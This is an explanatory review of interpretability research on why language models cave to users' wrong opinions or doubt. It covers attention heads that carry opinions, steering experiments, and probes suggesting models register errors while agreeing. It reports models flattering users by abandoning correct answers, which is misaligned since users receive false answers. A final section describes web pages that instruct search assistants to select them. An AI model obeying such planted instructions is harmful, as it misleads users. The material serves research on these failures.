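In one example, the correct answer is helium, option D, and hydrogen is option B. On the clean prompt, the model answers D. When the user says they believe the answer is B, the model answers B. The third version contains no opinion, but the researchers swapped the option letters for helium and hydrogen without moving the answer texts. The model again answers B, which is now correct because B stands for helium.

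Comparing only the first two versions would pick up everything that contributes to a B instead of a D, including the ordinary steps that carry any answer to the last token. Swapping the labels changes the letter in the same way without an opinion in the prompt. So a component that matters in both comparisons is probably part of normal answering, while one that matters only when the user states an opinion has something to do with the opinion.

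The researchers kept only questions that the model clearly knew. It had to answer correctly on the clean prompt and still choose the right answer after every swap of that answer's letter or text with a wrong option's. They then stated each of the three wrong options as the user's opinion. In Llama, at least one of the three changed the answer on 32.8% of these questions. The experiments on the model's internals used only the questions where the answer changed, each with the opinion that had shifted the answer most.

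### When the opinion reaches the last token

Chen and colleagues first patched the whole vector at the last token, one layer at a time, from the clean prompt into each of the other two. They took the logit of the original letter minus the logit of the new one, Δ, and calculated how far the patch at layer *ℓ* restored it:

$$\bar{\Delta}(\ell) = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}(\ell) - \Delta_{\text{changed}}}{\Delta_{\text{clean}} - \Delta_{\text{changed}}}$$

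Here "changed" means the unpatched run with the opinion or the swapped labels. Suppose D leads B by 4 on the clean prompt and trails it by 2 after the user names B. A patch that puts D ahead by 1 scores (1 + 2)/(4 + 2), or 0.5. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it restored the full original lead.

With swapped labels, Llama's score stayed near 0 up to layer 16 and jumped at layer 17. With a stated opinion, the score began to rise around layer 12, so something that favours the user's answer is already at the last token several layers before the model retrieves any letter. The logit lens also shows retrieval starting after layer 16. On the clean prompt, the correct letter's share among the four letters was still 0.23 at that layer, about chance, and then rose sharply. Sun and colleagues also found the decision head of Llama 3 8B at layer 17. Retrieval starts after layer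 17 in Mistral and after layer 27 in Gemma.

However, the label swap can miss part of how a model selects an answer, because it leaves the texts in place and the right text is in the same position in both prompts. Wong and colleagues found signs that models select an option by its content before they attach a letter to it. If the last token received "the fourth option" in layer 13 and the letter in layer 17, patching between the clean and swapped prompts would detect only the second step, because the first is identical in both. A stated opinion changes both steps, so a component that carried the ordinary selection could be mistaken for one that carried the opinion. The patching can't rule this out, but a later experiment with probes makes it unlikely.

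### Opinion heads and answer retrieval heads

Chen and colleagues next patched single heads at the last token. For Llama's heads up to layer 16, the correlation between a head's score with a stated opinion and its score with swapped labels was only 0.26. For heads from layer 17 onward, it was 0.85. They call the strongest early heads opinion heads, because these matter mainly when the prompt contains an opinion. The strongest late ones are answer retrieval heads, which bring the answer to the last token with or without an opinion.

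They then trained probes to predict letters from each head's output. When the prompt contained an opinion, the opinion heads' outputs strongly predicted the letter the user had named, but not the correct one. On the clean prompt, their outputs predicted neither. If these heads carried the ordinary selection of an option, the probes should have found the correct letter on the clean prompt, since letter and position always match there. The answer retrieval heads' outputs predicted the correct letter on the clean prompt and the user's letter after an opinion. In that respect, these heads behave like the decision heads in persuaded models.

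An opinion head could write the user's answer itself, or only a pointer to it, something like "the answer the user named", which later layers would use to find the answer in the prompt. Chen and colleagues tested this on open trivia questions. They paired unrelated questions, each with its own wrong opinion, and moved a head's output at the last token from the first question to the second. They then measured how much more likely the first question's wrong answer became on the second question. Moving an opinion head's output raised that likelihood by only about a fifth as much as moving an answer retrieval head's output did, which they take as evidence for a pointer.

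That reading is reasonable, but another is that an opinion head does write "hydrogen" directly, and later layers give it little weight because it makes no sense as an answer to a question about a capital city. An answer retrieval head acts later, so its output may not be discounted in this way.

According to Chen and colleagues, in the last step the late heads retrieve information from the wrong option instead of the right one. They infer this from patching whole head outputs. Restoring only the attention weights of the answer retrieval heads, as Sun and colleagues did for decision heads, would test this directly.

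### Removing the opinion signal

Every prompt in this set initially misled the model. Replacing the outputs of Llama's four strongest opinion heads with their clean outputs cut the share of answers that followed the user from 100% to 13.5%. The signal is less concentrated in the other two models. The table also gives results for ablation, which sets a single head's output to zero. Changes in accuracy are in percentage points.

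| Model | Heads patched together | Answers that still followed the user | Largest gain in accuracy from ablating one head | Largest loss on clean prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 13.5% | 44 | 6 |
| Mistral 7B | 10 | 18.6% | 16.0 | 4.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 | 23.0% | 17.8 | 5.3 |

Patching ten more heads in Gemma lowered its figure to 13.1%.

Patching removes only what the opinion changed in a head's output, while ablation removes everything the head does. Ablation can therefore damage unrelated abilities, but it doesn't require a clean version of the prompt. Chen and colleagues ablated each of Llama's opinion heads alone, ranked the heads by how well the model then did with and without an opinion in the prompt, and ablated them cumulatively in that order. Ablating a small set removed most of the sycophantic agreement and barely lowered accuracy on clean prompts. Mistral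 and Gemma required a broader set.

The ablation may reduce accuracy more on other questions. The model reliably answered all of these correctly, so its accuracy here is harder to reduce than on questions where its answers are less certain. The researchers also describe no separate questions for testing the combined ablation. If they chose the ablation order using the same questions, the result would look somewhat better than it is.

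A more serious gap is that the ablation experiments tested only wrong opinions. Users are often right, and a head that carries a wrong opinion presumably carries a correct one too. Shapira and colleagues found that pruning weights to reduce sycophancy also made models less willing to accept good corrections. Ablating opinion heads could have the same drawback, which researchers could measure simply by having a user give the right answer to questions the model gets wrong.

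The analysis included only opinions that changed the model's answer, so it doesn't show whether the opinion heads are just as active when the model resists. Llama resisted all three wrong opinions on about two thirds of the questions it knew. If the heads are equally active in those cases, the model represents the user's view and a later step overrides it. If they are less active, the model must determine how much the opinion counts before the opinion reaches the last token. Only the first possibility would mean that these heads relay information without weighing it, like the decision heads.

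### The same heads in other conversations

Chen and colleagues repeated the patching in other settings to find out whether the opinion heads depend on the original format. They compared each early head's score in each setting with its score in the first experiment. These are the results for Llama.

| Setting | Correlation with the first experiment | Shared heads among the ten strongest |
|---|---|---|
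| Trivia questions without options | 0.85 | 8 |
| Opinion in a second turn | 0.73 | 8 |
| Opinion phrased as a description | 0.86 | 8 |

The trivia questions come from TriviaQA, and the model writes its own answers. The user's wrong answer is the model's second choice, which another model has checked for plausibility. The prompt contains no option letters, so the heads can't be specialised for carrying them. It also has no option lines for an opinion to mark, so the opinion must change the answer in some other way.

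In the second-turn setting, the model first answers correctly, and the user then replies, "I don't think that's right. I believe the answer is (B)." In all three models, this reply made the model switch its answer on a larger share of questions than an opinion in a single message did.

Opinions phrased as descriptions also succeeded more often than the original ones. Instead of naming hydrogen, the user might refer to "the lightest and most abundant element". These descriptions share no content words with the option, so the heads can't depend on finding the same word in both places. Chen and colleagues also tested whether the opinion heads behave like induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. None of Llama's ten strongest opinion heads met both criteria.

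Most of these heads already do similar work before a model is trained to hold conversations. Chen and colleagues compared the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B with its base version, which lacks this training. Since a base model has no firm convention about who "I" refers to, they replaced the opinion with a bare statement, "The answer is (B)," for both versions. The two versions shared seven of their ten strongest early heads and nine of their ten strongest late heads.

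The late heads had almost the same average effect in the chat version (0.118) and the base version (0.117). The ten strongest early heads in the chat version averaged 0.116 there, but only 0.051 in the base version. Chat training therefore seems to strengthen an existing route from a proposed answer to the last token. A claim with no visible speaker works through much the same heads, which suggests that "opinion heads" is too narrow a name and that the heads' effect need not be sycophancy.

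### Doubt without an alternative

Pushback such as "Are you sure?" offers neither a reason nor another answer. Chen and colleagues reused the two-turn conversations but changed the user's reply to "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Llama switched to a wrong answer on 38.6% of the questions it knew, Mistral on 10.7% and Gemma on 0.8%. Gemma switched so rarely that there were only 12 usable examples, too few to study its heads.

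Llama's rate is higher than the 32.8% for stated opinions, although a question counted towards that figure if any one of three wrong opinions succeeded. It is also hard to defend as a response to evidence. Suppose the model gives D a probability of 90% and its second choice 4%, and that users are equally likely to voice doubt after any wrong answer. Switching to the second choice would make sense only if users were more than 22 times as likely to doubt a wrong answer as a right one:

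$$\frac{0.90}{0.04} = 22.5$$

A model that has learned how people talk may well treat a user's doubt as a sign of error, since people tend to question wrong answers more often than right ones. But doubt would have to be a very reliable sign of error to outweigh this much confidence in the original answer.

Pushback also works through different heads. In Llama, the correlation between the early heads' scores under pushback and under a stated opinion was only 0.27, and the two lists of the ten strongest heads had four in common. Restoring some heads' first-turn output helped the correct answer after pushback but hurt it after a stated opinion. Both conversations contain the model's first answer and the words "I don't think that's right", so neither can explain the difference by itself.

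Since the user has named no alternative, these heads have no proposed answer to carry. Chen and colleagues suggest that the heads instead suppress the model's original answer. Their probes support this, because several of the heads strongly encode the correct answer in the second turn. For a head to suppress the letter D, for example, its output would have to depend on which letter the model gave first.

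The evidence for suppression is still indirect. These heads encode the first answer, but so would heads that promoted it. Patching suggests suppression because it shows that the heads' second-turn output works against the correct answer. The researchers ablated the opinion heads but not these. If these heads do suppress the first answer, removing them should make the model keep its answer after "Are you sure?" and have little effect when the user names an option.

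If the account is right, the model responds to doubt with a sensible kind of change. A model should give its first answer less weight and fall back on the next best when it gets a credible warning that it has made a mistake. The fault would be that the heads respond too strongly to a warning with so little evidence behind it.

### Steering models against giving in to doubt

*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) studied the same kind of reversal in two smaller models, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B. The models gave free-form answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. After each answer, the user said, "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" GPT-4o graded the answers before and after this challenge.

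Without any intervention, Gemma changed 40.7% of its correct answers to wrong ones, and Llama changed 51.7%. Doubt also led the models to correct some wrong answers, but overall accuracy still fell between the first answer and the second, from 52.4% to 42.6% for Gemma and from 51.8% to 37.2% for Llama. Chen and colleagues measured only 0.8% in Gemma 2 9B, but theirs was a bigger model answering with single letters, on questions it had already answered correctly under every rearrangement.

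Genadi and colleagues trained probes to distinguish conversations in which the model gave in from those in which it held firm. In Gemma, a probe on the residual stream reached 99.6% accuracy at layer 15, and one on the MLPs 97.3% around layer 10. Among the attention heads, only a small group in the middle layers gave high accuracy. The researchers then used the weights of each probe, *w*, as a steering direction:

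$$h' = h + \alpha\,\sigma\,\frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

Here *h* is the activity of the component, *σ* is a scale factor and *α* sets the strength, with negative values steering the model away from giving in. The table shows the share of correct first answers that became wrong after the user expressed doubt.

| Intervention | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| System message asking for truthfulness | 40.7% | 37.5% |
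| Random direction, attention heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Probe direction, attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Probe direction, MLPs | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Probe direction, residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |

Probes read the information most accurately from the residual stream, but steering there has almost no effect on Gemma's behaviour and no more effect on Llama's than steering in a random direction.

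Steering the attention heads works best in both models, but the evidence is much stronger for Llama. The percentages are consistent with a test set of about 164 questions, a fifth of TruthfulQA. If that is the right size, Gemma reversed 35 of 86 correct first answers without steering and 31 of 90 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. Llama reversed 44 of 85 without steering and 21 of 84 with it. Part of Llama's improvement may have little to do with the learned direction, since a random push to attention heads also lowered its reversal rate by 9 points.

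A model can avoid reversals by never changing its answers, so it matters whether the models still corrected answers that were wrong at first. The reported accuracies imply that, after the user expressed doubt, Llama corrected about 25% of these without steering and 22% with it, while Gemma corrected about 24% without steering and 39% with it. These figures are rough, each based on fewer than a hundred answers, but they give no sign that steering made the models generally resistant to changing their answers.

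The same directions also reduced reversals on two other question sets, though the reduction was smaller than on TruthfulQA in three of the four comparisons. On MMLU, Gemma's reversal rate fell from 52.0% to 44.4% and Llama's from 63.9% to 58.8%. On ARC, a set of school science questions, Gemma's rate fell from 52.4% to 51.5% and Llama's from 53.4% to 46.7%. For Llama on MMLU, the system message alone lowered the rate slightly more than steering did, to 58.3%.

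Genadi and colleagues also compared their direction with one that earlier researchers had used to make models more truthful. Steering Gemma along the truthful direction made both its first and second answers more accurate but didn't change how often it reversed them, so making a model more accurate doesn't necessarily make it keep its correct answers. The two directions shared about a third of their 32 leading heads, and within heads they were slightly opposed, with an average cosine similarity of −0.22.

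To see what the important heads respond to, the researchers compared the 32 heads in Gemma whose probes were most accurate with the 32 whose probes were least accurate. During the second answer, the first group attended mostly to the end of the conversation, where the user expresses doubt and the model apologises. The second group spread its attention more evenly. Genadi and colleagues suggest that the first group gives too much weight to the user's disagreement and that steering interrupts this.

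The pattern fits that explanation but doesn't establish it, and they treat attention only as a diagnostic clue. The user's doubt has the same form whether or not the model gives in, so attention to it can't by itself distinguish the two outcomes. The model's apology results partly from the reversal, so a head that attends to "My apologies" may be following a decision already made. These experiments also don't separate heads that carry the doubt from heads that bring the new answer to the output, a distinction that Chen and colleagues drew with swapped labels.

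### Two routes to a wrong answer

Sun and colleagues traced the effect of persuasive appeals to the keys at the option lines. The opinion heads instead write to the last token, where later heads form their queries. An opinion favoring B could therefore change the query to match B while leaving the options unchanged.

The order of the text could explain much of this contrast. In Sun and colleagues' prompts, the appeal always comes before the options, so the option lines can carry its influence. In at least two of Chen and colleagues' settings, the opinion comes after the options. The second-turn opinions follow the model's first answer, and the bare statement for the base model comes just before the reply. The option lines are therefore the same with and without the opinion, so its signal has to reach the last token without passing through them.

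Placement can't be the whole explanation, because the last token can attend to an early appeal just as the option lines can. The appeals experiments offer some evidence that it does. Three of the lower-ranked heads in Llama 3 8B were in layers 14 and 15, within the range where opinions reach the last token in Llama 3.1 8B. These may be opinion heads responding to the user's stated belief, but no one has yet compared the two sets of heads.

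The studies also patched different token positions. Sun and colleagues patched earlier layers only at the option lines when tracing the target's name from the appeal to the decision heads. Chen and colleagues patched only the last token. Each study could therefore miss a contribution from the positions the other patched.

Opinions stated in a second turn, after the options, readily change answers. The option-routing feature alone can't explain this, because it would not let later text redirect a decision head to an option the user chooses. Either the heads that select an option respond to more than the feature's score, or later text can change the answer without redirecting them.

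Every appeal that Sun and colleagues used also stated the user's own belief, so comparing it with the clean prompt measures the combined effect of an argument and social pressure. The experiments on stated opinions test social pressure without an argument.

| | No argument | Argument for a wrong option |
|---|---|---|
| **User states no belief** | Clean prompt | Not tested in either study |
| **User states a belief** | Chen and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |

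The user's belief can't fully explain the appeals' effects, because all the appeals used the same framing and logical ones still lowered accuracy the most.

The untested condition would use the same appeals with a neutral introduction, for example as a passage that the user found and has no view on. Researchers could place each version before or after the options and patch both the option lines and the early heads at the last token. If removing the user's belief weakened only the signal at the last token, social pressure would be arriving through the query and the content of the argument through the keys. If the signal depended on the position of the text and not on the belief, the two studies' results would differ mostly because of how they arranged their prompts.

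## Whether the model still registers the right answer

When a model gives up a right answer under pressure, its internal activity may no longer mark the user's claim as false. Or the activity may still mark the claim as false even though the model agrees with it. In that case, researchers could monitor this signal or train the model to act on it.

Patching can't distinguish between these explanations, because the activity that restores the right answer comes from the clean run. A successful patch therefore doesn't show that the misled run still contained that answer.

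### Heads that respond to false claims

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) argues that models register a user's error even when they agree with it. The study tests twelve open models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia questions in two formats. In one, the user proposes an answer and asks, "Am I correct?" In the other, the model judges whether a statement is true or false, and nobody expresses a view. Both formats include right and wrong answers but use different questions.

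For each format, Pandey ranked the attention heads by how much their output at the last token depends on whether the claim is false:

$$w_h = \left\lVert W_O^{h}\left(\bar{v}_h^{\,\text{false}} - \bar{v}_h^{\,\text{true}}\right)\right\rVert$$

Here *v̄* is the average of what head *h* gathers from prompts with false or true claims, and *W_O* is the matrix that writes it to the residual stream. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 208 heads, 13 of the 15 highest-ranked heads were the same in both formats. Two unrelated rankings would share about one of their top 15. Across the twelve models, the shared proportion ranged from 40% to 87%, with a median of 67%.

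Heads that rank high on almost any task account for only part of the overlap. Tasks about sentiment or topic gave overlaps of 4 to 7 times the chance level, compared with 12 to 25 times for tasks about correctness. The result depends more on how the heads are ranked. When Pandey ranked them by patching, the two lists of 15 shared 10 heads in Gemma 2 2B and 11 in Qwen2.5 1.5B, but only 3 in Llama 3.1 8B. The evidence that the same heads serve both tasks is therefore much weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models in which Chen and colleagues found opinion heads.

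Pandey then set the outputs of Gemma's 13 shared heads to zero. The model's rate of agreement with wrong opinions rose from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy on true-or-false statements went from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that these heads control deference rather than knowledge.

The accuracy figure suggests that Gemma doesn't need these heads to detect falsehood, at least in that format, because it judges statements just as well without them. The heads seem to pass on a result from earlier components, and probably don't compute whether a claim is false themselves. The strongest ones attend to much the same punctuation and template words whether the user is right or wrong, so the vectors at those positions must already differ between the two cases.

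The effect of silencing also varies between models. The table shows how far it shifted the logits towards agreement with a wrong opinion. For comparison, Pandey silenced random heads with equally large output matrices.

| Model | Shared heads silenced | Shift towards agreement | Shift with matched random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 13 | +3.91 | +0.61 |
| Mistral 7B | 24 | +0.45 | +0.31 |
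| Qwen3 8B | 25 | −1.64 | −0.01 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 23 | +8.47 | +2.98 |
| Phi-4 14B | 16 | +0.99 | −0.56 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 51 | +4.60 | +0.17 |

In Mistral, the shared heads matter little more than random ones. In Qwen3 8B, which had agreed with every wrong opinion, silencing them had the opposite effect and lowered the rate of agreement by 61 percentage points. So the claim that these heads let a model resist pressure doesn't hold for every model.

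### An error signal or just a "no"

A simpler explanation for the overlap is that the shared heads could be carrying the coming reply rather than a judgment about the claim. Opinions and true-or-false statements both call for the reply "no" when they are wrong and "yes" when they are right. In Gemma, the direction these heads write along promotes words such as "neither" and "nothing" at one end and "yes" and "agreed" at the other. When Pandey removed the corresponding direction from a larger model, Gemma 2 27B, agreement with wrong opinions rose from 10.5% to 100%, as one would expect if the removal had left the model unable to answer "no".

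Changing the question to "Am I wrong?" would distinguish heads that carry an error signal from heads that carry the word "no". With the heads silenced, the model should answer a mistaken user "no" if they carry an error signal and "yes" if they carry the word "no".

Results from Qwen3 8B are some evidence against the simpler explanation. Pandey trained a probe to tell wrong opinions from right ones, then tested it on true and false statements. Its AUROC was 0.85, which is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen false statement as more likely to be false than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing would give 0.5. Qwen3 8B agreed with wrong opinions every time on a held-out set of questions. If it did the same on the probe's training questions, and agreed with right opinions too, the probe can't have learned to tell them apart by the model's reply. The model's activity must then have differed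 between false and true opinions even though it agreed with both.

The same model, Qwen3 8B, scored 50% on true-or-false statements, no better than guessing if half were true. So it contained information that could have helped it on this task but apparently didn't use it.

### Why silencing different heads has opposite effects

Silencing Pandey's heads usually makes models more sycophantic, while silencing opinion heads makes them less so. The two results are compatible if the heads push the answer in opposite directions. As a rough model, let *u* be the push from the user's opinion, *e* the push from the error signal, and *m* the resulting margin in favour of agreeing:

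$$m = u - e$$

Suppose the push from the opinion, *u*, is 3 and the error signal, *e*, is 4. The margin is −1 and the model disagrees, but removing the error signal raises the margin to 3 and the model agrees. If *e* is only 2, the margin is 1 and the model agrees, but removing the opinion's push lowers it to −2 and the model disagrees. Gemma 2 2B resisted 72% of wrong opinions, so removing the error signal could change many answers. Chen and colleagues used only prompts on which the opinion had already succeeded, where removing the opinion signal could change the most answers.

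The size of *u* also depends on who holds the opinion. *When Truth Is Overridden* reports that models agreed with a wrong answer less often when the prompt used "They believe" instead of "I believe".

The two studies found different heads because they compared different prompts. Chen and colleagues compared prompts with and without an opinion. Pandey compared prompts that all contained an opinion, so any signal that merely marks the presence of one cancels out. Chen and colleagues object that heads found through a comparison like Pandey's probably reflect truthfulness rather than opinion.

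The objection is reasonable, but it counts only against Pandey's description of the heads as a mechanism for deference. Pandey also claims that models register the error, and a head that tracks the truth while the model agrees with a falsehood supports that claim.

The rough model doesn't explain why silencing the shared heads lowered agreement in Qwen3 8B. Some of these 25 heads may also carry the user's opinion or help produce the word "yes".

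### Opinions with no right answer

Pandey's paper partly answers this objection. If the shared heads only tracked factual truth, they should have no special role when a user takes a side on a contested claim, such as that pineapple belongs on pizza. Pandey ranked the heads again on such claims and found that many of the same ones ranked highest. In Gemma 2 2B, four heads were in the top 15 on all three lists. This is 51 times the number expected by chance, but the ratio is so large only because the expected number is less than 0.1.

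The heads' outputs differ, however. The directions for wrong opinions and false statements are fairly similar, with average cosine similarities between 0.43 and 0.81 in their leading heads. The direction for contested claims is almost unrelated to the one for factual correctness, with a similarity below 0.14 in every model tested. Pandey infers that the heads do more than signal whether a statement is true.

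This shows that the heads can carry something else, but not that they carry deference. If they did, silencing them should change how readily a model sides with the user on contested claims, but it had little effect. Gemma's logits shifted slightly towards agreement, while Llama 3.3 70B agreed 6.5 percentage points less often. Pandey therefore claims no consistent role for the heads in this kind of agreement, so the objection from Chen and colleagues largely stands.

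The relation between factual and opinion sycophancy may also depend on the model. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that their representations are more unified in Gemma 3 12B than in Llama 3.1 8B.

### Behaviour changes while the signal remains

Pandey also checked whether training that makes a model less sycophantic alters the shared signal. One test compared Llama 3.1 70B with Meta's update, Llama 3.3 70B, which kept the base weights and changed the later training. Pandey trained two smaller models on 1,000 pairs of replies, each with one preferable reply. Half of the prompts contained a correct opinion, so that the models would not simply learn to disagree.

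| Model | Sycophancy before | Sycophancy after | Shared signal before | Shared signal after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B to 3.3 70B | 39% | 3.5% | 57 of 72 heads | 51 of 72 heads |
| Mistral 7B | 28% | 2% | AUROC 0.844 | AUROC 0.836 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 52% | 28% | AUROC 0.674 | AUROC 0.648 |

The AUROC figures again measure how well a probe trained on opinions separates true statements from false ones. They barely changed, and training on the same prompts with randomly shuffled preferences changed them even less. A model can therefore become much less sycophantic with little change in its error signal. This fits the idea that the signal was there before training, and that training changed how much it affects the model's answers.

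This result doesn't show that the signal would survive heavier training. Pandey adjusted only small matrices added to the attention layers, which would be unlikely to erase a representation. Gemma's signal was also weak at the layer tested.

Pandey describes the Llama update as masking the circuit rather than removing it, because deleting the sycophancy direction raised agreement by 10.5 percentage points in the old model and 27 in the new one. But after the deletion the new model agreed only about 30% of the time, less than the old model's 39% before the deletion. The update must have changed something besides the error signal, perhaps the strength of the push towards agreement.

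### Probes on the option lines

These experiments concern bare opinions. For persuasive appeals, the closest evidence comes from probes that Sun and colleagues trained on the vectors from which the decision heads compute their keys. They trained the probes to distinguish the tokens of the correct option from those of the persuasion target after an appeal had succeeded. On held-out questions, the probes' accuracy was 83% in Llama, 81% in Gemma, 90% in OLMo and 81% in Qwen.

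The held-out sets were small, with between 17 and 28 questions per model. A bigger problem is that the target differs from the correct option in three ways: it is false, the appeal argues for it, and the model goes on to choose it. A probe could reach the same accuracy by detecting only one of these differences. Sun and colleagues describe the classes as option roles within this set of prompts, and the result supports no stronger claim.

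Applying the same probes to other options would help. The table shows how a probe should label each option, depending on what it has learned to detect.

| Option tested | Truth or falsehood | What the appeal supports | The model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another wrong option, after a successful appeal | Target | Correct | Correct |
| The target, after an appeal that failed | Target | Target | Correct |
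| The right option, after a successful appeal for it | Correct | Target | Target |

Sun and colleagues removed the direction that the first probe had used, trained a second probe on what was left, and could still separate the two options. The option lines therefore differ in more than one way, and one of those differences could reflect which option is correct.

### Whether the right answer ever takes the lead

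If a model first settled on the right answer and then overrode it, the right answer might lead in the middle layers and fall behind later. *When Truth Is Overridden* looked for this in Llama 3.1 8B with the logit lens. At each layer, it scored each option *x* by where its logit *l* fell between the lowest and highest of the four:

$$\text{DS}(x) = \frac{l_x - \min(l)}{\max(l) - \min(l)}$$

When the user gave no opinion, the correct answer pulled ahead around layers 16 to 19. When the user gave a wrong opinion, the user's answer pulled ahead instead, and the model "never establishes a strong preference for the correct answer", according to the study. This doesn't fit the study's title very well, because the opinion seems to have kept the correct answer from taking the lead rather than displacing it later.

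This isn't evidence that the model failed to register the error. The logit lens detects only information in a form that is ready for output. It missed the early opinion signal that Chen and colleagues found by patching, so it could miss an error signal too.

Pandey reports a pattern closer to an override in two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B. At each layer, Pandey used the logit lens to compare prompts on which the model resisted a wrong opinion with prompts on which it gave in. The difference between the two groups peaked before the final layer and then shrank, which Pandey takes as a sign that the models compute the right answer before overriding it. But the comparison doesn't show this, because if the model had first leaned towards the right answer on the prompts where it gave in, the two groups should have looked similar in the middle layers and separated only afterwards. In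 Llama 3.1 70B, the difference was largest at the final layer.

### Sycophantic answers and other falsehoods

Even if a model registers that the user is wrong, it may not represent its own agreement as false. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, mainly with Llama 3.3 70B. They trained probes on five kinds of true and false statements: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgments. These probes transferred well from one kind to another.

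The researchers then applied the probes to sycophantic answers. They first recorded the model's answer to a science or mathematics question, then asked it again as a user who claimed expertise and preferred a particular answer. The probes distinguished cases in which the model switched to the user's answer from cases in which it kept its own with an AUROC of about 0.55, barely above guessing. A probe trained on all the kinds of falsehood together did well on every one, including sycophantic answers, so the different kinds have something in common that a probe trained only on ordinary statements doesn't detect.

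The gap was smaller in models without chat training. In a separate comparison, probes for ordinary truth reached 0.74 on sycophantic answers in the base versions of two Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Ying and colleagues suggest that chat training makes the model represent sycophantic answers less like other falsehoods, and that this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic.

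Pandey's probes transferred much better between sycophancy and falsehood, with AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.85 in three of four models. Pandey attributes the difference to the type of probe, arguing that probes fitted to the whole residual stream pick up irrelevant features. But according to Pandey's appendix, the probe behind these figures was also fitted to the residual stream. A more likely explanation is that the studies measured different things. Pandey probed the last token before the reply to detect whether the user's claim was false, while Ying and colleagues probed the model's own answer to detect whether the model had changed it to suit the user. A model could register that a claim is false and represent a change in its own answer quite differently.

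The study by Ying and colleagues also weakens Pandey's argument from contested claims, which relies on ordinary cosine similarity. Most of a model's activity varies along relatively few directions, and ordinary cosine counts all the others equally. Ying and colleagues compared probe directions *a* and *b* with a version that weights each direction by how much the activity varies along it, using the covariance matrix Σ:

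$$\cos_\Sigma(a,b) = \frac{a^\top \Sigma\, b}{\sqrt{a^\top \Sigma\, a}\,\sqrt{b^\top \Sigma\, b}}$$

This measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine. Two directions with an ordinary cosine below 0.14 may therefore still have much in common.

### What "knows" can mean

In the weakest sense, a model knows the right answer if it gives that answer when nobody is pushing for another. The main experiments on appeals and stated opinions ensure this by using only questions the model answers correctly without pressure, but that doesn't show what happens once the pressure begins.

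A stronger sense requires the misled run to contain information that marks the claim as false. Pandey's results support this for wrong opinions on trivia questions, at least in some models. This may still fall short of knowledge in the ordinary sense, since a probe could extract information from Qwen3 8B that the model's true-or-false answers didn't reflect.

One might also say that a model registers the right answer only if that information affects what it does. In Gemma 2 2B and several other models, removing the shared heads or their direction made the model more likely to agree with the user, so something they carry normally reduces agreement. This would be a simple kind of weighing, in which a sign of error counts against the user's view but is sometimes outweighed. Information can also be detectable without having this influence. When Ying and colleagues pushed Llama 3.1 8B along their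 general truth direction, which was good at detecting truth, the model became slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The evidence doesn't establish the stronger claim, suggested by the title of Pandey's paper, that the model treats its own answer as false while giving it. Pandey uses "lying" only for a measurable difference between true and false claims, without implying intent. Ying and colleagues found poor transfer, which suggests that chat models represent sycophantic answers differently from ordinary falsehoods.

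These findings don't show what happens after an appeal. A bare opinion gives the model little reason to revise its view of the facts, but a false argument might. A model that accepts the invented claim about whales could come to represent Noah as the right answer, and it would then register no error. Researchers could test this by measuring Pandey's error signal for the same wrong answer, first with a bare opinion and then with increasingly convincing appeals. The appeal would be overriding the model's assessment if the signal stayed strong while the model gave in, and changing that assessment if the signal faded.

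## When a web page tells the model to choose it

The appeals and opinions in the earlier experiments all came from the user. A search assistant also reads web pages, whose owners may profit if the assistant recommends their pages. Sun and colleagues therefore ran a second task, in which a model chooses among four web pages, one of which contains an instruction to choose it. They connect this task to generative engine optimization (GEO), the practice of writing web pages so that AI search tools retrieve, cite or recommend them.

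### How common and effective GEO is

Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues (2023), in *GEO*, introduced the term and reported that adding quotations, statistics or citations to a page could raise its visibility by up to 40%. That figure is narrower than it sounds, as Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, explains. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 the top five Google results for each query and rewrote one of them. They then measured the share of the answer's words that the model attributed to that page, with earlier words counting for more. Adding quotations raised this share from 19.3% to 27.2%, a relative gain of 41%. Every page was already in the prompt, so the experiment couldn't test whether a search tool would find it. For that, two probabilities matter:

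$$P(\text{cited}) = P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{cited} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

Suppose a search tool retrieves a page for 10% of relevant queries and cites it in 20% of those cases, or 2% of relevant queries overall. A rewrite that raises the citation rate to 28% brings the total to 2.8%. If the rewrite also lowers the retrieval rate to 7%, the total falls back to about 2%. Martinez reports that rewrites aimed at citations can impair retrieval. None of the techniques in the 45 studies he reviewed had a stable effect, over time and across platforms, on whether search tools find a page.

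Results for pages already in the prompt also conflict. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) reports an average gain of 36% from rewriting pages to match preferences learned from the search tools. In *C-SEO Bench*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) found most rewriting methods largely ineffective. They found that moving a page higher in the model's context worked better, and that the gains from rewriting shrank as more sites adopted the practice.

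In the more recent *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) invented 80 brands and published six product pages for each on the live web. The six products had the same specifications and almost the same price, but five of the pages had descriptions and reviews rewritten by GEO methods, a different one for each page. The researchers gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok the six pages' addresses and asked for a ranking. The page rewritten by CORE, a method that repeatedly revises text according to how a model ranks it, came first for 66% to 76% of the brands, compared with the 17% expected by chance.

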